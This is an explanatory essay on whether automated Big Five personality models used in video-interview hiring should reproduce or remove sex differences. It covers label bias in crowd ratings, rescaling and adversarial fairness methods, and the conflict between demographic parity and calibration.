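# Should Predictive Models Reflect Sex Differences in Big Five Personality Traits?

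## The Big Five traits, and how a model learns to predict them

Automatic personality assessment uses software to estimate a person's traits from a recording or a piece of writing. Most of this software works with the Big Five, psychology's standard description of personality, which covers five broad traits on which people differ by degree: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Recruitment is one of the software's main uses. In an asynchronous video interview, an applicant answers preset questions alone on camera, and a program turns the recording into trait scores that help a company decide whom to see next.

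Suppose such a program scores applicants' extraversion from a short video. Should it give women higher scores than men on average? *Normalise for Fairness* (Mohamed and Schuller, 2022) reports that strangers' ratings of extraversion in a public collection of YouTube clips correlate at 0.21 with the speaker being female. A program that learns from those ratings will tend to score women higher too.

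Much depends on where the gap came from. The women in the clips may really be more extraverted than the men. The raters may have scored women higher for the same behaviour. Or the program may have stretched a small difference into a large one. A difference between the average traits of two groups, a difference in the scores a program learns from and a difference in the program's output are separate quantities, and they need not be the same size. (A "sex difference" here is a difference between the averages of people recorded as women and as men. Most studies rely on what respondents state, and many papers call it a gender difference.)

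### Five traits and the levels beneath them

The Big Five came from the study of ordinary language. *On Text-based Personality Computing* (Fang, Giachanou and colleagues, 2022), a review of 60 studies, describes how several independent groups of researchers collected English words for the ways people differ, asked participants how well each word described them, and looked for sets of words whose ratings rose and fell together. The groups repeatedly found five such sets.

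Modern questionnaires measure the traits with short phrases. The Big Five Inventory-2, which Soto and John presented in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017), has sixty, twelve for each trait. Each phrase completes the sentence "I am someone who...", and respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Sample item | Item that counts the other way | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Is outgoing, sociable | Tends to be quiet | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level |
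| Agreeableness | Is compassionate, has a soft heart | Tends to find fault with others | Compassion, respectfulness, trust |
| Conscientiousness | Is dependable, steady | Tends to be lazy | Organization, productiveness, responsibility |
| Neuroticism | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility |
| Openness | Is curious about many different things | Has few artistic interests | Intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination |

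Half the items for each trait are scored in reverse, so a 2 on "tends to be quiet" counts as a 4 towards extraversion. This cancels out the effect of some people agreeing with nearly everything. The trait score is the average of the twelve answers. Soto and John prefer the names "negative emotionality" and "open-mindedness" for the last two traits. They chose the first because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis.

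The facets in the last column are narrower traits, each measured with four items. The number of facets is partly a matter of choice, and an older scheme by the psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae has thirty. In 2007 Colin DeYoung, Lena Quilty and Jordan Peterson analysed 75 facets from two earlier schemes and found two "aspects" within each trait, which form a level between facets and traits. The aspects of extraversion are enthusiasm and assertiveness.

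A broad trait score roughly predicts many things, but a narrow score is better at predicting behaviour that closely matches it. Broad scores can also hide differences between groups. If women scored higher on sociability and men on assertiveness, both parts of extraversion, the differences could cancel out and the groups' average extraversion scores would look alike.

### Who supplies the score

Personality traits cannot be measured directly, so someone has to judge them, in one of three ways. A self-report is a score computed from a person's own answers to a questionnaire. An informant report comes from someone who knows the person well, such as a relative or friend. A stranger rating comes from someone who has seen only a clip, a photograph or a text, and computer scientists call the result "apparent personality".

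Psychologists have relied heavily on people's ratings of themselves. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) pool earlier studies of ratings by other people and argue that the field badly underuses what family, friends and even strangers can add. Few projects collect all these kinds of ratings, but the voice study *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis* did. Speakers filled in a questionnaire, a relative or close friend rated them low, medium or high on each trait, and two experienced psychologists watched the full recording and marked each trait on a 15-centimetre line.

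People's ratings of their own personality agree only partly with other people's ratings of them. In *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), 646 American adults applied by video for a fictitious management traineeship. The applicants described themselves on a 100-item questionnaire, and at least three raters, each with nine hours of training, scored every applicant from the recordings. The study used HEXACO, a six-trait model related to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility and has "emotionality" roughly in place of neuroticism. The applicants' own scores and the raters' scores correlated at 0.42 for extraversion, 0.41 for conscientiousness and only 0.25 for agreeableness.

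A correlation of 0.42 means that the two sets of scores share about 18% of their variation. Careless rating cannot explain much of the rest, because the observers ranked applicants on extraversion very consistently with one another (a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect), and the questionnaire's internal consistency was about as high. Correcting for the noise in both measures would raise the correlation only to about 0.47, so the applicants and the observers seem to have been judging partly different things.

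### From labels to predictions

Whichever score a developer trains the model to reproduce is called the label. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) describe a typical case in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*. They recorded 511 college students in mock job interviews. At least three trained raters scored each student on the Big Five, and the average of their scores became the label. Software then turned each student's recordings into nearly 7,900 numbers, known as features. About 7,500 described words and phrases, 125 the voice, and 250 the face and body.

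The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the students, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups until every student had been in the test group. Its predictions of extraversion had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the raters' scores, similar to the agreement between applicants' self-ratings and their observers' ratings in *AVI-Personality*.

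Training consists of reducing an error. Write x for a person's features, y for the label and f(x) for the model's prediction. A common choice is to make the average squared miss over all n people in the training set as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ (y − f(x))²

Other developers use the plain distance between y and f(x), as Escalante, Kaya and colleagues did in *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) for their video and audio models. Either way, the formula includes the label but not the true trait.

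What follows from that takes two lines of algebra. Given enough data, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label among people with the same features, which statisticians write E(y | x). Now split the label into the true trait t and an error e, so that y = t + e. The model then learns

f(x) = E(t | x) + E(e | x)

If the errors are random slips, such as a misread question or a distracted rater, the second term averages out to zero. Such errors make learning slower and less precise but don't systematically raise or lower anyone's score. Label bias is an error that runs in one direction for one group, so it doesn't average out. Suppose raters add 0.2 points to every woman's extraversion. The second term is then 0.2 times the probability that a person with these features is a woman. If a voice is almost certainly female, the prediction rises by nearly 0.2, even if the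 developers never told the model anyone's sex. Booth and colleagues left gender out of their features but warned that pitch and other vocal qualities still reveal it.

Testing will not expose the raters' bias, because the same raters supplied the test labels. A model that copies the bias will look more accurate than one that corrects for it. Fang and colleagues think errors in personality scores probably pass into predictions in this way, and none of the 60 studies they reviewed dealt with the issue.

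The choice of label therefore determines what the model estimates. A model trained on self-reports estimates how people describe themselves, while one trained on strangers' ratings estimates how people come across to strangers. Zhang and colleagues had both and chose the observers' ratings, reasoning that a model receives the same outward behaviour that observers see and hear. That makes sense if the aim is accurate prediction, but it doesn't show that the observers were right about the applicants.

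Most video datasets use ratings by strangers, and *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) describes all existing benchmarks for apparent personality as tests of matching numerical labels. Some datasets collect these labels more carefully than others. For *Joint Modeling of Big Five and HEXACO for Multimodal Apparent Personality-trait Recognition* (2025), 200 observers filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire about people they watched on video. They knew none of the 1,010 people filmed, and at least five observers rated each video. The crowd workers who labelled the YouTube clips saw two people at a time and picked the more "friendly" one, and their choices became the label for extraversion. Friendliness arguably has as much to do with agreeableness, so a model can predict this label well and still measure something other than extraversion.

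Large language models have loosened this routine without removing human judgement. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of system. One asks a general-purpose model for a score without showing it any rated interviews, while the other uses a model that developers have trained further on labels. Their own design is a third kind. It converts the interview into text, finds interviewees who behaved similarly and whom people have already rated, shows those examples to three language models and averages their scores. When it was transferred between two interview datasets, its average squared error was 44% lower in one direction and 17% lower in the other than that of the best system that saw no examples. This design uses human ratings when it scores an applicant rather than during training, but bias in those ratings can still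 affect the score. A model that sees no rated interviews relies on links between behaviour and traits learned in its general training, where errors are harder to trace.

### The size of a gap

Psychologists usually express a difference between groups as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average):

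d = (women's average − men's average) / s

Suppose women average 3.50 on a five-point extraversion scale and men 3.22, with a standard deviation of 0.70 in each group. Then d = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40.

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, d alone determines how the groups compare. The two curves overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. At d = 0.40, the overlap is about 84%. A random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group with probability Φ(d/√2), or about 61%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. If the groups are the same size, sex accounts for d²/(d² + 4) of the variance in scores, or about 4%.

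So when the gap is 0.40, we can infer very little about any one applicant from their group. The gap matters more at the extremes. If the groups are the same size, about two thirds of the people in the top tenth would come from the higher-scoring group. The correlation of 0.21 in the YouTube ratings is equivalent to a d of about 0.43, so the gap in the opening case is almost the same size as the one in this example.

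The size of a sex difference can also depend on who rates the trait. In *AVI-Personality*, gender accounted for about 0.1% of the variance in conscientiousness when applicants rated themselves and 1.5% when trained observers rated them. Both figures are small, and only the one for the observer ratings, which served as labels, was statistically significant.

Because d is a ratio, it can grow without the two averages moving further apart. Booth and colleagues found that women scored higher than men on extraversion, with a d of 0.09 in the raters' labels and 0.49 in the model's predictions. Models' predictions tend to cluster towards the middle of the scale, and this model's ran from about 3 to 6 where the labels ran from 1 to 7, which shrinks the denominator of d. But halving the spread would only double d, to about 0.18, so something else probably increased it as well.

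Researchers disagree about what to do when a model's predictions differ between women and men. Mohamed and Schuller regard the difference in strangers' ratings as a fault in the labels, and want predictions to have the same distribution for both sexes. Booth and colleagues hold that a sound measure should show a difference between groups wherever one really exists, as a measure of height does. A third position is to keep sex out of the model's inputs and accept whatever gap remains. A more radical objection is that programs should not infer personality at all.

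## The case for removing sex differences from a model's output

Mohamed and Schuller accept that women and men may differ in personality. They cite a 2011 questionnaire study by Yanna Weisberg, Colin DeYoung and Jacob Hirsh, in which women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism and slightly higher on extraversion. They still want a model's scores to look alike for the two sexes. They argue that an unfair interview score can seriously harm the person who receives it, and that the employers who deploy such models probably already have policies against discrimination.

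Proponents make two arguments for removing sex differences from a model's output. The measurement argument is that the labels came from biased strangers, so the gap in the labels is an error that a model shouldn't copy. The ethical argument is that unequal scores do harm, whatever produced them. If part of the gap is real, the measurement argument only justifies removing the rest, but the ethical argument could still justify removing all of it.

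### Where the labels come from

Mohamed and Schuller worked with First Impressions, the collection of YouTube clips in the opening example. It contains 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds, each showing one person talking to a camera. Escalante and colleagues report that the clips came from 3,060 longer videos, with up to six taken from each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 345,018 pairs of clips, with one worker per pair, so the average clip appeared in about 69 comparisons.

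A Bradley-Terry-Luce model turned these choices into scores, in much the same way that chess federations turn wins and losses into ratings. The model gives each clip i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(worker picks i over j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

For each trait, software finds the strengths that make the workers' actual choices most probable and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Each clip is scored separately, so the same speaker can have several different extraversion scores, as *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) points out. The speakers' recorded sex is also a crowd worker's impression.

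In the 8,000 clips that Mohamed and Schuller used for training, the largest correlation between being female and a trait label is 0.21, for extraversion. The correlation is 0.17 for openness, 0.08 for conscientiousness and −0.02 for agreeableness. Workers also chose whom they would rather invite to a job interview, and that label correlates with being female at 0.07. This is a standardized difference (d) of about 0.14, compared with 0.43 for extraversion.

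Mohamed and Schuller note that most of these correlations are statistically significant and infer that the labels are systematically unfair. That doesn't follow, because significance means that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, and the gap would be just as significant if the women in the clips really were more outgoing.

*Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence of bias. It re-examined the workers' original choices between white speakers of the same sex, using software to estimate the speakers' age and attractiveness. Workers tended to pick the more attractive face, most strongly when both speakers were women. They also tended to favour younger women and, on most traits, older men. Personality alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

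When a pair contained a woman and a man, workers picked the woman as the more extraverted 55.3% of the time. After the conversion to scores, the woman had the higher score in 61.6% of the same pairs. Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that the conversion can magnify bias. But some of that increase would have appeared even with a perfect conversion. A single worker's choice is noisy, which pulls the raw percentage towards 50. The scores pool dozens of choices, which cancels much of the noise and makes a steady difference clearer. The 61.6% is about what one would expect from a d of 0.43.

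We can't tell from this how much of the extraversion gap is error. That would take a second measure of the speakers' personalities, and First Impressions has only the strangers' judgements. The questionnaire results that Mohamed and Schuller cite are also a problem for their remedy. If those results are right, the women in the clips should probably score higher than the men on agreeableness, but in the labels they don't. Correcting the measurement error would then mean widening the gap on that trait.

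### Rescaling the labels

Mohamed and Schuller's method changes the labels and leaves the rest of the training alone. From each label they subtract the average for speakers of that sex, and they divide the result by that sex's standard deviation. This gives the speaker's position relative to others of the same sex. They then multiply by the standard deviation of the whole dataset and add the overall average, which puts the scores back on the original scale:

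ŷ = ((y − μ_c) / σ_c) × σ + μ

Here y is the old label, ŷ is the new one, μ_c and σ_c are the average and standard deviation for sex c, and μ and σ are those for everyone.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men. The women average 0.50 and the men 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. The overall average is 0.48, and the overall standard deviation is slightly over 0.15. A woman with a label of 0.56 is 0.4 standard deviations above the average woman, so her new label is about 0.54. A man with the same label is 0.67 standard deviations above the average man, so his new label is about 0.58.

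The developers need to know each speaker's sex to do this, but the finished model doesn't take sex as an input. It has to pick up the information from the clip. In this example, an ideal model trained on the new labels would predict roughly

new prediction = old prediction − 0.04 × (P(woman | x) − 0.5)

where P(woman | x) is the probability that a speaker with features x is a woman. A speaker whose face and voice are clearly female loses 0.02, and one who is clearly male gains 0.02. So the method equalises the averages by treating the same behaviour differently depending on who seems to be performing it. If the raters gave women 0.04 too much for the same behaviour, this undoes their error. If they judged everyone correctly, a woman and a man who are equally extraverted now come out 0.04 apart.

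Mohamed and Schuller also prove a result about what the rescaling does to training. Write p for the model's predictions. Then

average of (ŷ − p)² = average of (y − p)² + 2 × Cov(p, y − ŷ)

The left side is the error that training now minimises, and the first term on the right is the error it would have minimised with the old labels. The equation comes from expanding both squares. The new labels have the same overall average and variance as the old ones, so everything cancels except the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here y − ŷ is the amount the rescaling subtracted from a label, which in the example is about 0.02 for each woman and about −0.02 for each man. The extra term is therefore roughly 0.02 times the output gap, so training penalises the model for scoring women higher on average.

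Mohamed and Schuller conclude that a competent model must trade accuracy against fairness unless its labels are unbiased. Accuracy here means agreement with the existing labels, including their mistakes, and they call any accuracy a model gains by copying the raters' bias an unfair advantage.

### What the rescaling achieved

The researchers trained one model on the original labels and another on the rescaled ones, then measured how strongly each model's predictions correlated with being female in 2,000 test clips.

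| Score | Original labels (training clips) | Predictions, ordinary training | Predictions, rescaled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Interview | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

(Neuroticism is missing because its correlations change sign between the paper's own tables. The dataset's makers recorded emotional stability, its opposite, which may be the reason.)

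Removing the gap hardly changed accuracy, which stayed at 91.58% for men and went from 91.81% to 91.79% for women. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a weak model scores high. Predicting the average label for every clip scores 88.15%. Escalante and colleagues found that this kind of guess would have beaten one of the four valid entries in a 2017 competition on the same dataset. An accuracy of 91.7% means that the average error is about 30% smaller than the guess's. Since sex accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the extraversion labels, removing the gap was unlikely to reduce accuracy much.

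The test was also easier than it looks. Escalante and colleagues report that 84% of the test clips came from videos that also supplied training clips, so a model can do well partly by recognising the speaker. This inflates both models' scores, and it probably doesn't explain why the gap shrank.

Rescaling by sex did not weaken the correlations with race; the one between predicted extraversion and being African-American went from −0.12 to −0.14. When Mohamed and Schuller rescaled within each of the six combinations of sex and race, the correlations with both sex and race fell to around 0.05 in size, and accuracy fell by about 0.3 points. One of the six groups, Asian men, had only 82 clips from which to estimate an average.

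### Changing the weights, the features or the inputs

Shen Yan, Di Huang and Mohammad Soleymani had already tried two other remedies on First Impressions in 2020. One was reweighting, which makes clips from the smaller group count for more in training. With 3,650 clips of men and 4,350 of women, each man's clip gets a weight of about 1.10 and each woman's about 0.92. That helps if a model has learned too little from the smaller group. But reweighting leaves the labels unchanged, so the average woman's label is still higher than the average man's, and Mohamed and Schuller rightly say that reweighting cannot fix this gap.

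The other remedy was adversarial training, which uses three small networks. One condenses the clip's features into a shorter description, another predicts the trait from that description, and a third predicts the speaker's sex from it. Training adjusts the first network to make the trait prediction more accurate and the sex prediction less accurate. This should remove information about sex from the description while keeping information about personality. But a feature such as vocal pitch may carry both, and Mohamed and Schuller say that Yan and colleagues' adversarial models did only slightly better than always predicting the same value.

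They tested both remedies, and the predictions remained about as closely correlated with sex as the ordinary model's. Across the settings they tried, the adversarial models either predicted poorly or made predictions that still revealed the speaker's sex. They used a small neural network for the adversarial version but trained a different, stronger kind of model on the rescaled labels, so some of the adversarial version's weakness may come from the choice of model rather than the fairness method.

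A developer can also adjust the inputs. *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on mock interviews that trained raters had scored for hireability. The study used 262 women and 262 men whose average ratings were almost identical, so any gap in the output came from the model and the features. If an employer had selected the top tenth of the unadjusted model's predictions, the less favoured sex would have been chosen at an average of 0.76 times the rate of the other. Standardising each feature separately for women and men raised that ratio only to 0.81, and a second model could still predict sex almost perfectly from the adjusted features. Removing the features that best predicted sex raised the ratio to 0.87 but lowered the rank correlation with the raters' scores from 0.46 to 0.38, a much larger loss of accuracy than Mohamed and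 Schuller found.

Nobody on either side of the debate should want to keep a gap like that one, since the labels had none. (Rescaling by group runs into a legal problem in American hiring, where Congress barred separate norms for test scores in 1991.)

*MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment* (Putra, Azizah and colleagues, 2024) applies to First Impressions a method that avoids recording anyone's sex, partly because European data protection law restricts the collection of such data. A second network looks for clips the model predicts badly and gives them more weight. This can help a group that the model serves poorly, but it won't remove label bias, because errors are still measured against the labels.

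Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, treat sex as a confounder, something that affects both what a clip looks like and what label it gets. Their worry is that a model meets several agreeable women in training and then reads female faces and gentle voices as signs of agreeableness. The standard correction is to predict the trait as if the speaker belonged to each demographic group in turn, and then average those predictions according to how common the groups are:

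P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, c) × P(c)

Computed exactly, this sum would give the same behaviour the same score and leave a gap only where women and men behave differently. Their network approximates it by mixing learned average features for each group into the clip's own features. The difference between women's and men's average predictions was 0.058, compared with 0.062 for the best earlier model on that measure. This is a small improvement for a method built to remove the influence of sex, and the averages are still far from equal.

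### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Mohamed and Schuller say that outputs should ideally reflect "equal opportunity". They describe this as similar distributions of predictions in each group and measure it by comparing the size of the model's errors. Most researchers instead use the term to mean that people who truly qualify for a positive decision have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Zhu and colleagues adapt this second definition to scores by comparing the average predictions for women and men whose labels are above some threshold.

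What Mohamed and Schuller are really after is demographic parity, which requires that predictions be distributed alike in each group. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) gives a formal definition that amounts to

P(prediction ≤ t | woman) = P(prediction ≤ t | man), for every score t

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can easily conflict. Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men qualify, and a model passes 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. Equal opportunity holds, but 24% of women and only 16% of men pass, so demographic parity fails. However, equal opportunity requires a trustworthy record of who qualifies, because biased labels affect who is counted as qualified.

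This weakens the ethical argument somewhat. Mohamed and Schuller worry that an individual will get a worse interview score because of their sex. Parity prevents that harm if the gap in the labels is an error, but causes a little of it if the gap is real, because a woman and a man who are equally extraverted then get different scores and one of them may miss an interview. In that case parity also breaks calibration, the requirement that a given score mean the same thing for a woman as for a man. In First Impressions, the interview label slightly favours women, so men stand to lose from the gap.

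A defender of parity could reply that equal access to jobs for women and men matters more than a small loss of accuracy about individuals. That position is coherent even if the personality measurements are accurate. They could also say that extraversion has little to do with most jobs, so even a real gap in it shouldn't affect who gets hired. If that is true, the obvious response is to stop scoring applicants on extraversion.

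An auditor can also test whether an applicant's score changes when only their apparent sex changes. *Behind the Screens* (2025) describes such an audit for video interviews, in which a generative network alters an applicant's protected attributes and the auditor compares the scores. The auditor does not need access to the model's internals. This test gets closer to the individual harm than comparing group averages does, provided the alteration leaves the applicant's behaviour unchanged. Its result can differ from that of a demographic parity test. A model that ignores sex entirely would pass the audit but still show an output gap if women and men behaved differently on camera. Training on rescaled labels might close that gap but produce a model that fails the audit.

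### How much parity, and where

In 2022, Mohamed and Schuller wrote that few researchers had studied fairness in regression, the prediction of scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Statisticians have since developed much of the theory.

A near-zero correlation between sex and predicted score does not guarantee parity. Suppose the predicted scores average 0.48 for both women and men, but their standard deviation is 0.15 for women and 0.18 for men. Sex and score are then uncorrelated. If the scores follow bell curves, about 7% of women and 11% of men still score above 0.70, and that difference matters to an employer who interviews only the top scorers. Mohamed and Schuller's rescaling matches the spread of the labels as well as their average, but it assumes that the labels' distribution has the same shape in both groups. In their simulation where one group's labels were skewed and the other's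 were not, the rescaled scores still contained some information about group membership.

Matching people by rank within each sex avoids that assumption. For example, a woman who outscores 70% of women gets the same final score as a man who outscores 70% of men. When the two distributions differ only in their average and spread, this gives nearly the same result as rescaling. A developer can apply it to the outputs of an existing model, and *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) shows when this kind of adjustment is as good as any possible method. However, matching by rank requires each applicant's sex during scoring, while rescaling the labels requires it only during training.

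*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) warns that full parity often causes a severe loss of accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the size of the gap between groups. If the spreads are equal and accuracy is measured by mean squared error, parity raises the best possible predictor's error by exactly the part of the variance that sex accounts for. For the extraversion labels in First Impressions, that is about 4% of the variance. The loss can be more serious for outcomes like income, where gaps between groups can be much larger.

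The same paper proposes requiring parity only at chosen ranks or cut-offs. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, enforce it only in the tails of the distribution and leave everyone else's predictions closer to the most accurate ones. This suits hiring quite well. If a company interviews everyone above 0.70, the ethical argument is a reason to equalize the proportions of women and men above 0.70, but not to adjust scores near 0.40.

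*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also relaxes the requirement, by letting the two distributions differ slightly. This could appeal to someone who thinks the gap is partly real and partly caused by the raters, since they could try to remove only the part the raters caused. But these methods treat the recorded label as the standard of accuracy, so they can't measure how large that part is. To decide how much difference to allow, a developer would need evidence about the sex difference from a source other than the labels.

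## The case for letting a model's output follow measured differences

Suppose a developer had evidence that women really are more extraverted than men by 0.40 standard deviations on average. A model that gave both sexes the same average score would then be wrong about at least one of them, and probably both. Opponents of parity hold that a prediction should be the best available estimate of the truth about a person, whether or not the group averages are equal.

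### Accuracy as a standard of fairness

Much of this case comes from research on criminal and medical risk scores. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that similarly risky people should often be treated similarly, based on the most accurate risk estimates available. Those estimates may use a person's sex where that improves accuracy.

One example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without regard to sex. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who treated everyone with a 7 alike would therefore hold women to a stricter standard than men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men, and in 2016 its supreme court accepted the practice because it promotes accuracy.

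Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) rewrote the paper under the same title and added an example about a recommendation to test anyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%. They estimate that 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans meet that threshold. Testing 75% of each group would mean raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. This would harm people in both groups, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a test and some White Americans at low risk would have an unnecessary one.

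That argument doesn't fully apply to hiring, because nobody wants an unnecessary blood test, while nearly every applicant wants an interview and a company can offer only so many. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat limited places as a separate problem, using college admissions as their example. They prove that several fairness rules almost always leave a college with less academic preparation and less diversity than some other policy would. But they say this result does not extend to demographic parity. An employer who values equal access could therefore choose parity without making a logical error.

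Corbett-Davies and Goel would still object to building that choice into the scores. They recommend separating the statistical problem of estimating risk from the policy problem of deciding how to act on it. By that reasoning, a hiring model should estimate extraversion as accurately as possible, and the employer should then decide openly whether to adjust for group differences. Rescaling the labels mixes the two problems, and an employer who buys the model may never learn that someone made a policy decision on its behalf.

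The 2023 version is softer than the original, conceding that the legal, political and social benefits of leaving out race or sex may sometimes outweigh the loss of accuracy.

### Separate models for women and men

Accuracy may also require interpreting the same behaviour differently in women and men. *Comparing Approaches for Mitigating Intergroup Variability in Personality Recognition* (An and Levitan, 2018) cites research linking vocal pitch with dominance in American men, discipline in German men and dullness in American women. If such differences are real, a single model for everyone will average them out. Corbett-Davies and Goel advise fitting a separate model for each group in such cases, provided the labels are accurate.

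An and Levitan tried this on recordings of 346 native speakers of American English or Mandarin Chinese, all speaking English. The speakers answered 24 biographical questions and lied in some of their answers, because the recordings were made to study deception. Each speaker had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The models classified speakers as high, medium or low on each trait, using one stretch of speech at a time that lasted less than four seconds on average. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

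| Trait | One model for everyone | Women only | Men only | Women who are native English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 39% | 34% | 32% | 48% |
| Conscientiousness | 33% | 26% | 31% | 38% |
| Extraversion | 31% | 35% | 31% | 47% |
| Agreeableness | 33% | 32% | 34% | 27% |
| Neuroticism | 35% | 43% | 29% | 40% |

The women-only models did significantly better than the model for everyone on extraversion and neuroticism, while the men-only models didn't significantly beat it on any trait. Overall, splitting by sex alone seems to have helped very little. If women and men supplied equal amounts of speech, the split raised accuracy on neuroticism from 35% to 36% and lowered it on openness from 39% to 33%. Part of the reason may be that the men-only models had less than half as much training data.

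Splitting by both sex and native language worked better, and accuracy on conscientiousness rose in all four groups. The 48% figure for openness is the best of dozens of results. It compares one model's accuracy on native English-speaking women with another model's accuracy on everyone, so those women may simply have been easier to classify. An and Levitan present the trends for particular traits and groups as hypotheses to check on other data.

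They also tried standardising the features separately for women and men, the same method Booth and colleagues later used to shrink an output gap. This adjustment significantly improved only the conscientiousness model, from 33% to 35%.

An and Levitan's experiment doesn't show whether average differences between women and men help a model predict. They balanced the high, medium and low examples in training, so a women-only model couldn't learn that women more often score high on neuroticism. Any real gain had to come from differences in how women and men express the traits in speech. They reported accuracy but not average predictions, so we don't know how much their models' predictions for women and men differed on average.

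Other speech research gives some support to separate models. *Transfer Learning for Personality Perception via Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023) cites a study of French speech clips in which models trained only on men, only on women or only on journalists predicted extraversion better than a model trained on all three groups. Those models predicted strangers' ratings, though, which are usually easier to predict than self-reports. *Identifying Personality Traits Using Overlap Dynamics in Multiparty Dialogue* (2019) cites an earlier comparison in which models recognised observed personality better than self-assessed personality.

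### Why calibration and parity conflict

People who want accurate scores usually check them for calibration by group, which requires that people with the same score have the same average true trait, whichever group they belong to. If S is the score and T is the true trait, then

E(T | S = s, woman) = E(T | S = s, man), for every score s

A stricter version also requires both averages to equal s, so that people given a score of 4 actually average 4. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the scores and doesn't depend on any later decision.

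When the true averages differ, a model cannot satisfy both calibration and demographic parity. In the earlier example, women average 3.50 on extraversion and men 3.22. If a program gives everyone either a 3 or a 4, strict calibration requires each group's scores to average out to that group's true average. So 50% of women and 22% of men must get a 4, which violates demographic parity.

If we then impose parity by giving a 4 to half of the men as well, the men's scores average 3.50, but their true average is still 3.22. Men with at least one of the two scores must therefore be less extraverted, on average, than the score indicates, so that score no longer means the same for a man as for a woman.

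The same result holds for any number of scores. A group's average trait level is the average of E(T | S = s), weighted by the share of its members who get each score. Calibration makes E(T | S = s) the same for women and men, and parity makes the weights the same, so if both hold, the true averages must be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this point briefly in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, after proving a better-known theorem about yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffends. The theorem combines calibration with two "balance" conditions: the people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should the people who don't. They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

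*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows a related result for yes-or-no outcomes, that several fairness criteria, including equal error rates, cannot all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. An earlier version of the paper (2016) traces the racial differences in COMPAS's error rates to this situation.

These theorems mostly concern the scores given to people with the same outcome, though people sometimes cite them as if they were about parity. Perfect prediction would remove the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem describes, but not the conflict with parity, because perfect predictions reproduce the true gap between groups exactly.

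### How much a person's sex should count

If the aim is the most accurate estimate for each person, we can calculate how much their sex should affect it. We can model the evidence about someone, such as a questionnaire score, as X = T + E, where T is the true trait and E is random error. The reliability of the evidence is the share of its variance that comes from the trait, Var(T) / Var(X).

The best straight-line prediction of T from X has a slope of Cov(T, X) / Var(X). Since the error is unrelated to the trait, Cov(T, X) equals Var(T), so the slope is simply the reliability. Call it w. The line also passes through the group's average, μ, which gives

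best estimate = w × X + (1 − w) × μ

This is Kelley's formula, named after the statistician Truman Kelley. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) explains that the estimate equals the evidence itself when the evidence is perfectly reliable, and the group's average when the evidence is worthless.

If women and men have different averages, a woman and a man with identical evidence get estimates that differ by (1 − w) times the gap between the averages. The table below applies this to the running example, where the gap is 0.28 points, or 0.40 standard deviations. The woman and the man both have a reading of 4.00, first from a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 and then from a video signal that correlates 0.4 with the trait within each sex. The signal's reliability is 0.16, the square of that correlation.

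| Evidence | Weight on the evidence | Estimate for the woman | Estimate for the man | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.80 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 0.08 |
| Video signal | 0.16 | 3.58 | 3.34 | 0.34 |

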